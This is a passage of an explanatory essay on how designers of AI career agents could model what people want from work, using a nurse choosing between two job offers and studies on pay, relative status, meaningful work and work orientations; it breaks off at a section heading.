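# Can a machine model what people want from work? Pay, status and meaning as a problem for designers of AI agents

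## What an agent would have to know about a worker

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to achieve an objective its designers built or trained into it. Some agents give career advice or recommend vacancies, and others take over part of a person's work. All of them need some model of what people want from work. Besides money, people care about their hours, how others regard them, and whether the work is worth doing. Labour economists infer these wants from the jobs people take and the wages they give up. Psychologists ask people about their motives and record how they feel. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting machines to pursue what people intend, study how a program could learn these wants and what happens when it learns them badly.

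### Two job offers

Suppose an insurer offers a nurse $80,000 a year to review claims, and a hospital offers her $72,000 to work on a ward. She asks an AI agent which offer to take.

Her preferences are her own ranking of the outcomes open to her. A utility function turns that ranking into numbers, giving higher numbers to outcomes she prefers. For a simple choice like this one, only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling them all doesn't change which offer ranks first. The machine-learning counterpart is a reward function, which scores states or actions one step at a time, and the agent looks for the course of action with the largest total. If the reward is her monthly salary, the claims job scores about $6,667 and the ward $6,000, so the agent recommends the claims job.

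"Maximise pay" is a proxy objective, an objective that leaves out or misstates part of what the person cares about. It appeals to designers because the salary is on the offer letter and they have to guess at everything else. The obvious repair is to add a term, so that the utility of the ward job is its salary plus *v*, the number of dollars a year that working on the ward is worth to her in itself. The ward job then has the higher utility if *v* is above $8,000. An agent that maximises pay has in effect set *v* to zero without asking her. But *v* has to cover the patients, the night shifts, the colleagues and what her family thinks of insurance companies, and it could easily be negative.

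An agent that always chose the highest salary would very likely get many of its users wrong. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) put hypothetical choices to 2,699 people in the United States: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a nationally representative telephone sample, and students at Cornell University. One choice was between two jobs, alike except that one paid $80,000 and left time for seven and a half hours' sleep, while the other paid $140,000, had unusual hours and left time for six. In the national sample, 75 per cent said they would take the $80,000 job, compared with about 30 per cent of the students. Another scenario offered identical work at two companies, for $105,000 where colleagues averaged $120,000, or for $100,000 where colleagues averaged $85,000. Of the Denver patients, 46 per cent picked the lower salary.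 These were not real job decisions, and workers do not always do what they say about pay.

Alignment theorists worry about giving a machine the wrong purpose. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people cannot easily interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they want. A designer can write the purpose by hand, as with "maximise pay", but more often a training process now derives it from data, such as records of the vacancies people applied for or their ratings of past advice. The purpose then depends on what those data measure, and data about "what people want" can measure quite different things.

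### Four meanings of "what she wants"

What a nurse wants from work might mean the offer she accepts, what she says when asked, or how she feels hour by hour on the ward or at the claims desk. It might also mean the job she would endorse if she had the facts and time to think. These differ often enough that a designer can't just use whichever is easiest to collect.

For each pair of options, Benjamin and colleagues asked people which they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. The two answers matched 83 per cent of the time, but the mismatches were lopsided. In the choice between sleep and salary, 12 per cent of the Denver patients expected to be happier with more sleep but thought they would choose the money, while 1 per cent did the opposite. The same lean towards money appeared in all seven scenarios that set money against something else, including time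 with friends and a shorter commute.

In the scenario closest to the nurse's decision, Benjamin and colleagues described two summer internships. One was extremely interesting work that the student was passionate about, but it would not help their career. The other would probably be boring but would help them get a job. Of the students who expected one to make them happier than the other, 62 per cent named the interesting one. Only 30 per cent of them chose it.

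Part of that gap may come from the questionnaire, because people who see both questions side by side may think they ought to answer them differently. When Benjamin and colleagues put the questions to separate groups, the average gap between choice and predicted happiness shrank from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4. The internship scenario was one of those where answers shifted, so the figures of 62 and 30 are not firm. But a gap remained, and the students mostly stood by it. Only 7 per cent said yes when asked whether any such mismatches in their answers were mistakes.

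To find out what else mattered to the students, the researchers had them compare the options on eleven other aspects of life, then measured how much of the variation in choices each set of answers accounted for. Across all ten student scenarios, predicted happiness alone accounted for 38 per cent. Adding the other aspects raised this to just 41 per cent, with most of the increase coming from sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status. On that average, predicted happiness looks like a decent stand-in for choice. It looks much worse for the internships, where it accounted for 24 per cent of the variation and the other aspects raised the figure to 37 per cent. Predicted happiness did best on a choice between a free apple and a free orange, but a career agent deals with decisions more like the internships.

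The study also has a rough measure of whether people endorse their own choices. Some respondents were also asked which option they would *want themselves* to choose, and in 28 per cent of cases the answer differed from the option they thought they would choose. This involved little reflection, since people answered within moments and learned nothing new in between. Nobody in the study had to accept a job, so the 28 per cent measures a gap between two things people said.

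### Mood at work and satisfaction with life

Economists have long had a reason to expect work to feel bad. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that the real price of a thing is the toil and trouble of acquiring it. In 1871 William Stanley Jevons described a worker who carries on until the pain of a little more labour outweighs the value of what it would earn. Later textbooks replaced the pain with the leisure a worker gives up, but still treated the wage as compensation for hours. Smith also noticed that disagreeable jobs have to pay more, and labour economists have since built on that idea. But the simplest model ignores what a person does all day. Two jobs with equal hours differ only in pay, so a nurse should switch to reviewing claims if it pays more for the same hours.

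The feelings people report while working fit the old picture of work as a burden better than one might expect. *Are You Happy While You Work?* (Bryson and MacKerron, 2013) analysed about 1.3 million responses from 20,946 people in paid work in the UK. A smartphone app, Mappiness, prompted them at random moments to rate how happy and how relaxed they felt and to say where they were, who they were with and what they were doing. Of 40 activities, only being sick in bed ranked below working for happiness. The same people rated their happiness about 8 points lower on a 100-point scale while working than at other times. After adjustment for whatever else they were doing, the gap was 5.4 points, compared with 3.5 for waiting in a queue.

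App users were younger and richer than the country as a whole, and the box they ticked read "Working, studying", although the analysis included only people who had a job when they signed up. Bryson and MacKerron point out that better-off people tend to have better jobs, so the wider population may feel even worse at work. Compared with not working, the total effect of working was a drop in happiness of about 2.9 points for people at home and 6.5 points for people at their workplace. Working on weekday evenings or at weekends lowered happiness by roughly another two and a half points. If the insurer lets the nurse work from home in office hours while the hospital puts her on nights, mood data of this kind favour the insurer. But talking and socialising while working brought happiness back to about its level outside work, and a ward probably has more conversation than a claims queue.

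Bryson and MacKerron concluded that work is a "disutility", something people do only for a reward, but their own figures leave room for doubt. When they adjusted for how relaxed people said they felt, the happiness penalty for working fell from about 8 points to 0.8. That could mean stress explains most of the unhappiness, in which case a calm job would hardly reduce happiness. It could also mean very little, since people rated happiness and relaxation seconds apart on the same screen, and a bad mood would lower both ratings.

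Even if paid work feels this bad, losing it can make people less satisfied with their lives. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998) followed West German men aged 20 to 64 through yearly surveys between 1984 and 1989. Each year the men rated their satisfaction with life as a whole from 0 to 10. Satisfaction fell by 1.19 points on average among men who went from a job to unemployment, and rose by 1.12 among those who found work again. Unhappiness may have led some men to quit, but satisfaction fell by 1.40 points among those who lost their jobs involuntarily, so quitting cannot explain the whole drop.

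Lost income explains little of the drop in well-being. Unemployed Germans lost roughly 40 to 50 per cent of their previous income, yet when Winkelmann and Winkelmann adjusted for household income, the remaining effect of having no job was much larger than the effect of the lost money. The discussion paper *Unemployment*, which also uses surveys that follow the same people over time, attributes 7 to 15 per cent of the total loss of well-being to lost income and the rest to factors unrelated to income. According to IZA World of Labor's *Unemployment and happiness*, one of the main drivers is the failure to live up to a social norm that people should work, and unemployment hurts more where that norm is strong. The evidence from the yearly surveys covers only men, so it is an unreliable guide to the size of the effect for the nurse.

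People thus rate working as one of the worst parts of the day and rate their lives much lower when they can't do it. Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, measured both things in the same people. They interviewed 714 people in Berlin and the Magdeburg region, about half of them in full-time work and half long-term unemployed. Each person rebuilt the previous day episode by episode and rated the feelings that went with each one. For every episode *j* the researchers calculated *A<sub>j</sub>*, the average rating of the positive feelings minus the average rating of the negative ones, and weighted it by *h<sub>j</sub>*, the share of waking time the episode took up:

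score for the day = Σ *h<sub>j</sub>* × *A<sub>j</sub>*

On average, the employed and the unemployed felt equally good over the day. The employed felt better during similar activities, but the unemployed spent the hours when others were at work on things they enjoyed more. On Sundays, when few people work, the employed felt better. The unemployed were still substantially less satisfied with their lives. Only about 15 per cent of the unemployed people approached agreed to be interviewed, so the exact tie may not hold more widely. *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being* (Hoang and Knabe, 2021), which used nationally representative British data for 2014–15, again found that working was among the least enjoyable activities of the day, but found no clear sign that employed and unemployed people feel differently when they do the same things.

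Designers should recognise the formula, because it scores each step and adds up the scores, as a reward function does. An agent that maximised this total for the nurse would have little reason to recommend either job over no job. An agent that maximised her satisfaction with life would urge her to take a job, but the unemployment studies would not help it choose between the ward and the claims desk, because they compare having a job with not having one.

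Life satisfaction does seem to match choice more closely than mood does. Among the Denver patients, Benjamin and colleagues found that 11 per cent of answers about life satisfaction contradicted the patients' choices, compared with 17 per cent for each of two questions about happiness. Life satisfaction is still a separate measure from choice, and people disagree about whether an agent should aim at a person's preferences at all, in any of these senses.

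### Three levels of success

An agent's model of the nurse might have to meet any of three standards, depending on what the agent will do with it.

The easiest task for an agent is to predict what a population chooses. A hospital planning its recruitment needs to know how many nurses would accept $8,000 less to do ward work, but not which ones. Even this requires data from the right population, because the same choice between sleep and salary split 75 to 25 in the national telephone sample and about 30 to 70 among Cornell students.

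Predicting what one person will choose is harder than predicting how a population will divide, and a program can do well on the population while doing badly on individuals. In the internship scenario, about 70 per cent of students chose the boring option. A program that assigned "boring" to a random 70 per cent of students and "interesting" to the rest would match the population exactly, but it would be right about any individual student only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), which is not much better than a coin toss. A program that always guessed "boring" would be right about 70 per cent of individuals but badly wrong about the population.

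The most demanding standard is knowing what the worker would endorse. If the 28 per cent mismatch between what people would choose and what they would want themselves to choose carried over to the nurse, an agent that predicted her every choice would still recommend the wrong option more than a quarter of the time. What she would endorse is also much harder to check than what she chooses. Anyone can see which offer she accepts, but no comparable event shows what she would have endorsed. The agent could ask her again after a year on the ward, but that year may have changed what she wants.

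## Describing pay, status and meaningful work as variables

Whichever of these standards a designer aims for, the agent needs a list of what a job can offer a person and a way to put a number on each item. For the nurse, that means splitting up *v*, the single sum that covered everything about the ward except its salary. Psychologists have found that people are bad at judging what others care about and that their errors run in a predictable direction, so a designer who takes the quickest route and writes down what seems obvious is likely to get the list wrong.

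### Why a designer's guess leans towards money

Extrinsic motives are wants for what the work brings, such as pay or job security. Intrinsic motives are wants for the work itself, such as learning something or doing a worthwhile job. *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships* (Heath, 1999) reports four studies of how well people judge the mix of these motives in others. In the first, 74 business students at the University of Chicago ranked eight motives by how much each mattered to them, then predicted how three other groups, including customer service representatives at Citibank, would rank them. Heath promised $10 to anyone whose predictions came close enough to the real rankings.

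The students ranked an extrinsic motive first for themselves 22 per cent of the time, but expected 85 per cent of the representatives to do so. On average they predicted that the representatives would rank pay first, followed by security, benefits and praise from a manager. The representatives actually ranked developing their skills first, doing something worthwhile second and pay seventh. About half the students expected to win the $10, and 12 per cent did. If they had submitted their own rankings as their predictions, 62 per cent would have won.

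People also misjudged the motives of colleagues they knew. Heath repeated the exercise inside the Citibank unit with 25 managers and 29 representatives who dealt with each other every day. Managers still overrated how much the representatives on their own teams cared about extrinsic rewards, and representatives thought that even a friend on the team cared more about these rewards than they did themselves. In another of the studies, students judged a classmate from a description of the classmate's last job. Students who found the job appealing saw almost no difference between the classmate's motives and their own, while those who disliked it assumed the classmate was there for the money or the security. A software designer who would hate to work nights on a ward may well assume that nurses do it for the pay.

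Heath measured accuracy against what people said about themselves, and people may understate how much they care about money. He replies that the students only had to predict what others would *say*, so a good guesser would have allowed for this. His reply supports the finding that the guesses were poor, but it doesn't show that the representatives cared as little about pay as they said. Benjamin and colleagues found that people tend to favour money when they choose, even when they expect another option to make them happier. A designer who took "pay comes seventh" literally could misjudge the nurse's decision as badly as one who ranked pay first.

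### What workers mention when nobody offers a list

A designer could avoid guessing by asking workers an open question. Belot, Liu and Triantafyllou (2026), in *In Their Own Words*, asked 500 full-time employees in the United States, aged 30 to 55, what they liked best and least about their jobs. The researchers had first read the answers of 100 other workers and listed 20 features that people praised and 20 that they complained about. They then gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, each answer with the definition of one feature at a time, and it returned "yes" if the worker had mentioned that feature and "no" otherwise.

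Among the things workers liked about their jobs, 43 per cent mentioned flexible working arrangements, 39 per cent relationships at work, 33 per cent autonomy, 32 per cent the tasks themselves, 26 per cent pay and benefits, and 18 per cent the meaning of the job. The most common dislike was relationships at work (28 per cent), followed by pay (27 per cent) and hours and workload (25 per cent). Belot and colleagues write in their abstract that long hours and heavy workloads rank above pay among the dislikes, but pay is slightly ahead in their own counts.

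These percentages are probably too high. As a check, the researchers labelled 100 answers from the main survey themselves. For the likes, GPT-4 found 86 per cent of the features they had found, but they agreed with only 57 per cent of the features it marked. If these rates are accurate, GPT-4 marked about one and a half times as many likes as the researchers did (0.86 ÷ 0.57). The ranking of features is more reliable than the percentages if the errors are spread evenly across features, but they may not be.

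How often people mention something is also a poor guide to how much it matters to them. When Belot and colleagues asked the same workers to rate a list of items, 78 per cent rated pay and benefits highly important, although only about a quarter had mentioned pay in answer to either open question. Relationships had been the most common dislike and the second most common like, yet only 49 per cent rated them highly important. People with a decent salary have little reason to mention it, while those with an awful colleague are likely to bring that up. Open questions are good for discovering what belongs on a designer's list, but the weights have to come from another source.

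They can also miss things. The 40 features include the firm's reputation and the worker's career prospects, but not the worker's standing among colleagues. Either people don't care about their standing, or they don't mention it when a researcher asks what they like about their job.

### Pay

An offer letter states pay as a number, but the designer still has to decide whether to score it by the year or by the hour. Suppose the ward job is three twelve-hour shifts a week and the claims job is a forty-hour week. That is 1,872 hours a year against 2,080, and both jobs pay $38.46 an hour, so the $8,000 gap between the offers comes entirely from working longer. An agent can score annual pay and deduct points for hours separately, or it can score hourly pay. If it scores hourly pay and also deducts points for long hours, it penalises the claims job twice for the same thing.

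Then there is the shape. An extra $8,000 means more to someone on $20,000 than to someone on $72,000, which economists call diminishing returns. The usual way to build this in is to replace pay with its logarithm:

*u*(*w*) = ln *w*

where *w* is pay and *u* is the utility it brings. Under this rule, equal percentage rises add equal amounts of utility. Going from $72,000 to $80,000 adds ln(80/72), or about 0.105, which is exactly what someone on $180,000 gains by going to $200,000. Going from $20,000 to $28,000 adds about 0.336, so the same $8,000 does three times as much good.

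The logarithm never changes which of two salaries is higher, so an agent that considers only pay gives the same advice with or without it. It matters when the agent weighs pay against something else. When *v* was a sum in dollars, the nurse preferred the ward if it was worth more to her than the $8,000 gap in pay, however high the two salaries were. On the logarithmic scale, she prefers it if it is worth more than 0.105. If both salaries doubled, 0.105 would correspond to a gap of $16,000. A designer who uses the logarithm therefore assumes that people give up a share of their pay for a better job, rather than a fixed sum. Economists usually assume the same when they estimate willingness to pay, the share of pay a worker would give up for some feature of a job.

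Nothing forces the choice of the logarithm, which is one member of a family of curves:

*u*(*w*) = *w*<sup>1−γ</sup> / (1 − γ)

The parameter γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra money loses its value. At γ = 0 the curve is a straight line, and as γ approaches 1 it behaves like the logarithm. At γ = 2, the $8,000 is worth about ten times as much to the person on $20,000 as to the nurse, compared with three times under the logarithm. An agent that serves both cleaners and surgeons will give noticeably different advice depending on γ, and the designer has to estimate or choose its value.

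The logarithm also causes a problem near zero pay, where ln *w* falls without limit. An agent that averages over possible outcomes would therefore reject any job with even a tiny chance of a year without pay. The standard fix is to count everything the person has to live on, such as savings, benefits and a partner's earnings. If the nurse's partner earns $60,000, the household has either $140,000 or $132,000, and the gap in utility between the offers shrinks from 0.105 to 0.059. An agent given only the two offer letters would then overrate the importance of the salary by almost 80 per cent, though it would get it about right for a nurse who lives on her salary alone.

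### Status

The pay formula uses only the nurse's own circumstances. Status is a person's standing in the eyes of others and depends on how those others stand, so measuring hers also requires data about other people. In the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, almost half of the Denver patients chose the lower salary when it put them above their coworkers, and a model containing only *u*(*w*) predicts all of those choices incorrectly.

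Economists handle this by adding a second term. In Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, a worker's satisfaction *S* is, in slightly simplified notation:

*S* = *u*(*w*) + *r*(*w* − *m*) + *e*

Here *m* is what she believes her colleagues typically earn, *r* is how she feels about the difference, and *e* covers personal quirks. To find the shape of *r*, the researchers needed something that changed *m* but not *w*.

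In March 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* put online a searchable database of what California paid its public employees, including everyone at the University of California except students and casual workers. Card and colleagues emailed a random selection of employees at three campuses to tell them about the site. A few days later they surveyed all employees about their pay, their jobs and whether they planned to look for another one. The email raised the share of people who had used the site from 19 per cent to almost half. At the Los Angeles campus, 87 per cent of those who used the site because of the email checked the pay of colleagues in their own department.

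The email changed nobody's salary, but it lowered satisfaction by about a tenth of a standard deviation among people who earned less than the median for their department and type of job. It also raised the share of them who were "very likely" to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. People above the median reported no change. The effects were concentrated in the lowest-paid quarter of each department. Since the email only got an extra 28 per cent of people to look up salaries, the effect on those who did could be up to three and a half times as large.

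Low-paid workers could have welcomed the news that colleagues earned more, because a colleague's higher salary suggests what the employer will pay for similar work and so what they might earn later. If people had mostly thought that way, satisfaction would have risen among the lowest paid. Card and colleagues concede that someone can expect higher pay later and still report being less satisfied today, so the two reactions may be mixed together.

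Only about a fifth of employees answered the survey, and those who had received the email were a little less likely to answer, which could have skewed the results. To check, Card and colleagues sent some people at the Los Angeles campus a nearly identical email about a site that listed only the pay of top administrators. This email reduced survey responses just as much, but it had no such effect on the low-paid. It is less clear whether people acted on their dissatisfaction. Two to three years later, departures among the lowest-paid quarter were about 2.3 percentage points higher in the group that had received the email, but this estimate is too imprecise to rely on. California was also in a deep recession, which made quitting riskier.

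The simplest version of *r* that fits these results is a penalty for earning less than one's colleagues and nothing for earning more. Suppose the median is $90,000 at the insurer and $70,000 on the ward. The nurse would be $10,000 below the median in the first job and $2,000 above it in the second, and only the first difference would count. Card and colleagues also found that a person's rank among colleagues predicted the reaction better than the size of the gap in dollars. If four of her five colleagues earn $1,000 more than she does, her rank is low but the gap is small, so a model based on the gap would predict little reaction.

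The model also needs the right comparison group. For administrative and support staff, comparing people with their own department gave a clearer pattern than comparing them with the whole campus, while lecturers and professors seemed to compare themselves with a wider group. The nurse may compare herself with the other nurses on the ward, with the friends she trained with, or with her sister. Pay is also only one mark of standing. If her family thinks badly of insurance companies, the status term should include that too, but no salary database contains it.

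Two consequences are awkward for an agent. The first arises because *m* is a belief. An agent that tries to help the nurse by showing her what her future colleagues earn is doing what the email did, and the information may make the job worse for her, though she might still want to know.

Status is harder to improve for many users than for one. An agent that advises one nurse can look for a ward where she would rank high, but an agent that advises every nurse in a city can't move them all above the median, because each one who rises pushes another down. Awards and job titles work the same way, since a nurse of the year award is worth having largely because the other nurses didn't get it. An agent that adds up its users' status scores could spend a lot of effort redistributing status without raising the total.

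### Meaningful work

Meaningful work is work that the worker finds worth doing for its purpose or content, apart from its rewards. Researchers can measure it by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "My work makes the world a better place". They can also keep the pay and the task the same, change only how pointless the task seems, and measure how much more money people want to continue.

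*Man's search for meaning* (Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec, 2008) used Lego to vary how meaningful a task was. EconEdLink's *Other Things Matter* (2020), a teaching case about the study, describes two sources of that meaning. One is recognition, where somebody notices the effort. The other is purpose, where the worker sees the task as part of a larger aim that people value. Recognition is close to status but needs no ranking, since a manager can notice everybody's work.

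The subjects were 40 male Harvard undergraduates, 20 in each of two groups, according to the blog post *Looking for Meaning in Lego* (2008). They earned $2.00 for the first Lego figure they built and 11 cents less for each one after that, according to The Decision Lab's *Dan Ariely*, and they could stop whenever the next one no longer seemed worth it. In one group, the experimenter put each finished figure on the desk, where the builder could see them accumulate. In the other, which the researchers named after Sisyphus, the experimenter took each figure apart.

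Builders whose figures stayed on the desk made 10.6 on average and those in the Sisyphus group made 7.2, according to *What can Legos and a Canadian power trio teach us*, a blog post by the consultancy Root Inc. The pay fell by a known amount with each figure, so these averages convert roughly into money. The typical Sisyphus builder stopped when the next figure would have paid about $1.21, and the typical builder in the other group stopped at about 83 cents. Keeping the figures intact on a desk for a few minutes was therefore worth about 37 cents apiece. Ariely and colleagues report that people consistently demanded more money for the less meaningful version of a task, across different kinds of task. They also found that people's productivity had a stronger effect on how much work they did when the work seemed meaningful.

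A toy-building experiment with forty students is very different from a nursing career, and watching someone dismantle your work is insulting as well as pointless. Still, the effect was larger than people expected. In a talk captioned on VoiceTube, Ariely says that people who only heard the experiment described predicted that the first group would build about one more figure. If the averages above are right, the actual difference was more than three. People got the direction right but the size wrong, which resembles what Heath found and should worry a designer who plans to set the weight on meaning by intuition.

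In an experiment closer to ordinary paid work, reported in *Breaking monotony with meaning* (2013), Chandler and Kapelner hired people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to label cells in images. According to *Meaning at Work* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2025), some workers learned that the cells were tumour cells and that their labels would help researchers identify them, while others got no explanation. Ashraf and colleagues count it among the studies in which people accept lower pay for work with a clear mission. Both groups did the same labelling, so a designer who describes a job only by its tasks would give the two versions the same score. The nurse might see the claims job differently if she knew whether her reviews caught fraud or delayed people's operations.

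Both experiments changed what people knew about the use of their work. Ashraf and colleagues instead studied a programme that had people work out what they personally find worthwhile and then see whether their job fits. A large consumer goods company ran the programme, called "Discover Your Purpose". Participants did two weeks of reading and reflection, then spent a day in small groups telling stories about their childhood, a hard challenge, an interest outside work and a success. Each participant wrote a sentence about what their stories had in common. The researchers randomly chose which of almost 3,000 entry-level office workers in 14 countries would receive an invitation, and 65 per cent of those invited took part.

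The workshop changed nobody's duties or salary, but invited employees left the company at a yearly rate 2.8 percentage points above the 13.2 per cent in the other group. The share who performed below the expected standard fell by 2.6 points, from about 10 per cent. About half of that fall came from weak performers leaving and half from people doing better in their existing jobs. This evidence suggests that discovering what they find meaningful can lead people to stay or leave, depending on the job.

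So a designer can't attach a meaning score to an occupation and apply it to everyone who does it. Ashraf and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary administrative assistants. One loves order and finds meaning in building a good filing system, while the other cares about fairness and finds it in speaking up for colleagues who are afraid to. The variable therefore needs two labels, one for the person and one for the job. Their model is also unusual in that meaning makes an hour of work less of a burden, whereas in the nurse's example *v* was a bonus on top of the salary.

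The workshop, a day of structured reflection, had apparently also changed the preferences that a designer would want to record. In a survey six months later, which fewer than half of the employees answered, the differences between men's and women's priorities had narrowed among those invited, and both cared less about work-life balance. Invited men were also slightly more likely to take parental leave, so their behaviour changed as well as their answers. An agent that asks the nurse a long series of thoughtful questions about her purpose may similarly get answers she would not have given beforehand.

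### How people differ

Even a designer who could measure pay, status and meaning perfectly would need to know how much weight each person puts on them. Psychologists have a rough classification for this, which Nikolova (2025) reviews for economists in *Work Orientations and Economics*. People with a *job* orientation work to earn a living, while those with a *career* orientation work for promotion and recognition. People with a *calling* orientation see the work as an end in itself and an important part of who they are, though they don't necessarily find it pleasant.

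In 1997 Amy Wrzesniewski and colleagues introduced a questionnaire that measures whether people see their work as a job, a career or a calling. Researchers now often use a ten-item version. People rate how far they agree that, for example, their main reason for working is financial, that they expect to be in a higher-level job in five years, or that they would carry on with their work unpaid if they were financially independent. In the original sample of 196 university employees, roughly a third fell into each category. The split was the same among the sample's 24 administrative assistants, who all did much the same work. That is a small group, but later studies of accountants and IT project managers also found a mix within a single profession. Nurses are a standard example of people with a calling, but some are surely there for the salary, so a designer who built that assumption into an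 agent would be repeating a stereotype.

Researchers disagree about how to score the answers. The simplest method puts each person in the category where they score highest, but it can't represent a nurse who works mainly to pay her mortgage and also thinks the work matters. Some psychologists treat job and calling as opposite ends of one scale, so that more of one means less of the other. Nikolova's Dutch survey of more than 2,000 workers is evidence against that view, because the correlation between the two scores was only 0.39, much too weak for a single scale. One study that supports the single scale surveyed unemployed people and left out two of the questions about working for money, which may explain part of the disagreement. For an agent, a separate score for each orientation is safer because it can represent either view without losing information.

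The scores can also change over time. Wrzesniewski found them stable over six months, but a seven-year study of amateur musicians found that their sense of calling declined, even among those who had started with a strong one. In a study of Chinese students, most lost some of their sense of calling as they moved from university into work. An agent that questioned the nurse when she qualified would need to ask her again some years later.

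For the population as a whole, the broadest recent figures come from Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, who surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. He sorted workers into four profiles by what mainly attaches them to their job:

| Profile | What the person mainly values | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Purpose, learning or contributing to society | one third |
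| Transactional | Pay and benefits | 26% |
| Community | Belonging and company | 23% |
| Status-driven | Recognition and prestige | 17% |

The status share may be an underestimate, since people seem reluctant to volunteer that motive, and the University of California employees reacted to their colleagues' pay whether or not they would have called themselves status-driven.

Jacobs found the profiles spread very evenly across income levels and across white-collar and blue-collar jobs, so designers can't assume that low earners work for money and high earners for meaning. An agent that knew only the nurse's salary and occupation could do little better than guess the most common profile, and it would be wrong about two people in three.

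Jacobs also asked people what guaranteed income, as a percentage of their current salary, would persuade them to leave their job. If work were only a burden endured for the wage, everyone would leave for 100 per cent, and most would accept less. A majority said they would leave for their full salary, which fits the low mood that people report while working. But 20 per cent said they would stay even if offered 120 per cent, including 21 per cent of low earners, 18 per cent of middle earners and 22 per cent of high earners. A nurse who turned down 120 per cent of her ward salary would be refusing $86,400 a year to leave, so the job would be worth more than $14,400 a year to her beyond its pay. But this compares the ward with having no job at all, and she might feel just as attached to the claims desk. The question was also hypothetical, and some people may have doubted that any guaranteed income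 would last.

The profiles predicted these answers only weakly. The median intrinsic worker wanted 80 per cent of their salary to leave, and the median transactional worker wanted 70 per cent. After Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation, country and personal characteristics, the average difference was about two percentage points, or five to six once he allowed for those who refused every offer. Nearly one in four intrinsic workers refused every offer, while many others with the same profile would have left for less than they were earning. An agent could therefore classify the nurse correctly and still be poor at predicting how much pay she would give up to work on the ward.

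## Combining the motives in one objective

An agent that has scored the nurse's two offers for pay, status and meaning still needs one number per offer before it can rank them. The simplest way to get one is to multiply each score by a weight and add up the results:

*U* = ln *w* + *a* × status + *b* × meaning

*U* is her utility, *w* is her pay, and *a* and *b* set how much status and meaning count relative to pay. Pay needs no weight because only the ranking of the offers matters. Suppose the ward scores 1 for meaning, the claims desk scores 0, and the two tie on status. The ward then has the higher utility if *b* is greater than 0.105, the claims job's lead on pay.

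The sum is easy to explain to the nurse, and a designer can estimate its weights from people's choices between jobs. But the sum assumes that each motive keeps its weight regardless of the others. A point of meaning adds *b* whether the job pays $20,000 or $200,000, and a pay rise is worth as much to a nurse who loves the ward as to one who dreads it. More pay can then never leave her worse off if the rest of the job stays the same. Psychologists and economists have argued for decades about whether that is true.

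### Whether pay weakens the other motives

*Motivation Purity Bias*, by the management researchers Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa, traces the argument to an experiment that the psychologist Edward Deci published in 1971. Students solved puzzles on three days. Deci paid one group for each puzzle they solved on the second day only, and never paid the other group. The paid group tried harder on the second day but did less than the others on the third, when neither group was paid. Deci explained that people work out their own motives partly by watching themselves. Someone who sees herself solving puzzles for money concludes that she does it for the money, so she has no reason to continue when the money stops.

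Deci measured what people did once the pay had stopped, whereas Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *Pay Enough*, measured performance while pay was still on offer. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a university admissions test. Every student got 60 shekels for turning up. A quarter got nothing more, and the other three groups got 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer. Students with no extra pay averaged 28.4 correct answers, those on 0.1 shekels averaged 23.1, and those on 1 and 3 shekels averaged 34.7 and 34.1.

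A second experiment followed 90 pairs of Israeli high-school students who went door to door collecting for charity. The unpaid pairs brought back 239 shekels on average. Pairs promised 1 per cent of what they collected brought back 154, and pairs promised 10 per cent brought back 219. A larger payment produced more effort than a small one, but a small payment produced less effort than no payment in both experiments.

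Each of these drops is only moderately strong evidence, because a gap that large would turn up about one time in ten even if the small payment made no difference. Much of the drop also came from people who barely tried. Eleven students paid 0.1 shekels gave fewer than 16 correct answers, compared with six of the unpaid students. Without those low scorers, the averages were 30.7 for the paid students and 33.1 for the unpaid, a difference small enough to be chance. Among the charity collectors, nine of the thirty pairs paid 1 per cent collected nothing, compared with three of the thirty unpaid pairs.

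Gneezy and Rustichini think that people read an offer of money as information about what kind of arrangement they are in. Without pay, the quiz is a challenge and collecting donations is a good deed. A small payment turns both into badly paid jobs. Their everyday example is a professor who has to move to a smaller office and gets an extra $200 a month in compensation, which may be worse than getting nothing. They conclude that a designer can't assume that adding one incentive leaves the value of the others unchanged. The weighted sum makes that assumption. A utility function that jumps at zero pay would fit their data, though they call such a model artificial. In the published version, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), they discuss several interpretations.

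Most people don't expect a small payment to lower performance. Gneezy and Rustichini offered 53 other students 1 shekel for each question a quiz-taker got right, and let them choose whether to pass on a tenth of it to the quiz-taker. Of the 53 students, 87 per cent chose to pay, which cost them money and probably lowered the quiz-taker's score, on which their own pay depended.

A jump at zero pay doesn't affect the nurse's decision, though, because both her offers are for salaried jobs. The jump would matter if she asked the agent whether to accept $5 an hour for the hospice visits she now makes for free.

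Pay can also interfere with status. In an experiment at Princeton, 161 undergraduates could raise money for a charity by repeatedly pressing two keys for up to five minutes. Some did it in private, while others had to tell the room afterwards how much they had raised and whether they had also earned money for themselves. Among students working for a charity they thought their peers approved of, the unpaid ones averaged 548 pairs of key presses in private and 822 in public. Those who were also paid averaged 740 in private and 702 in public. The public average was lower with pay than without it, but not by enough to rule out chance.

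The likely explanation is that onlookers can't tell whether a paid student is being generous or making money, so they give the student less credit for the effort. Finger fatigue doesn't explain the result, since students who got a large bonus for speed averaged 1,290 pairs. A similar trial with exercise bikes at a university gym also found that payment increased effort only in private, although the researchers introduced the payment in the last weeks of the trial rather than at random. Neither study found that pay clearly reduced effort, even in public. In the formula, the status score for a job would have to depend on how the job pays and on who knows about it.

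### The case that pay does little harm

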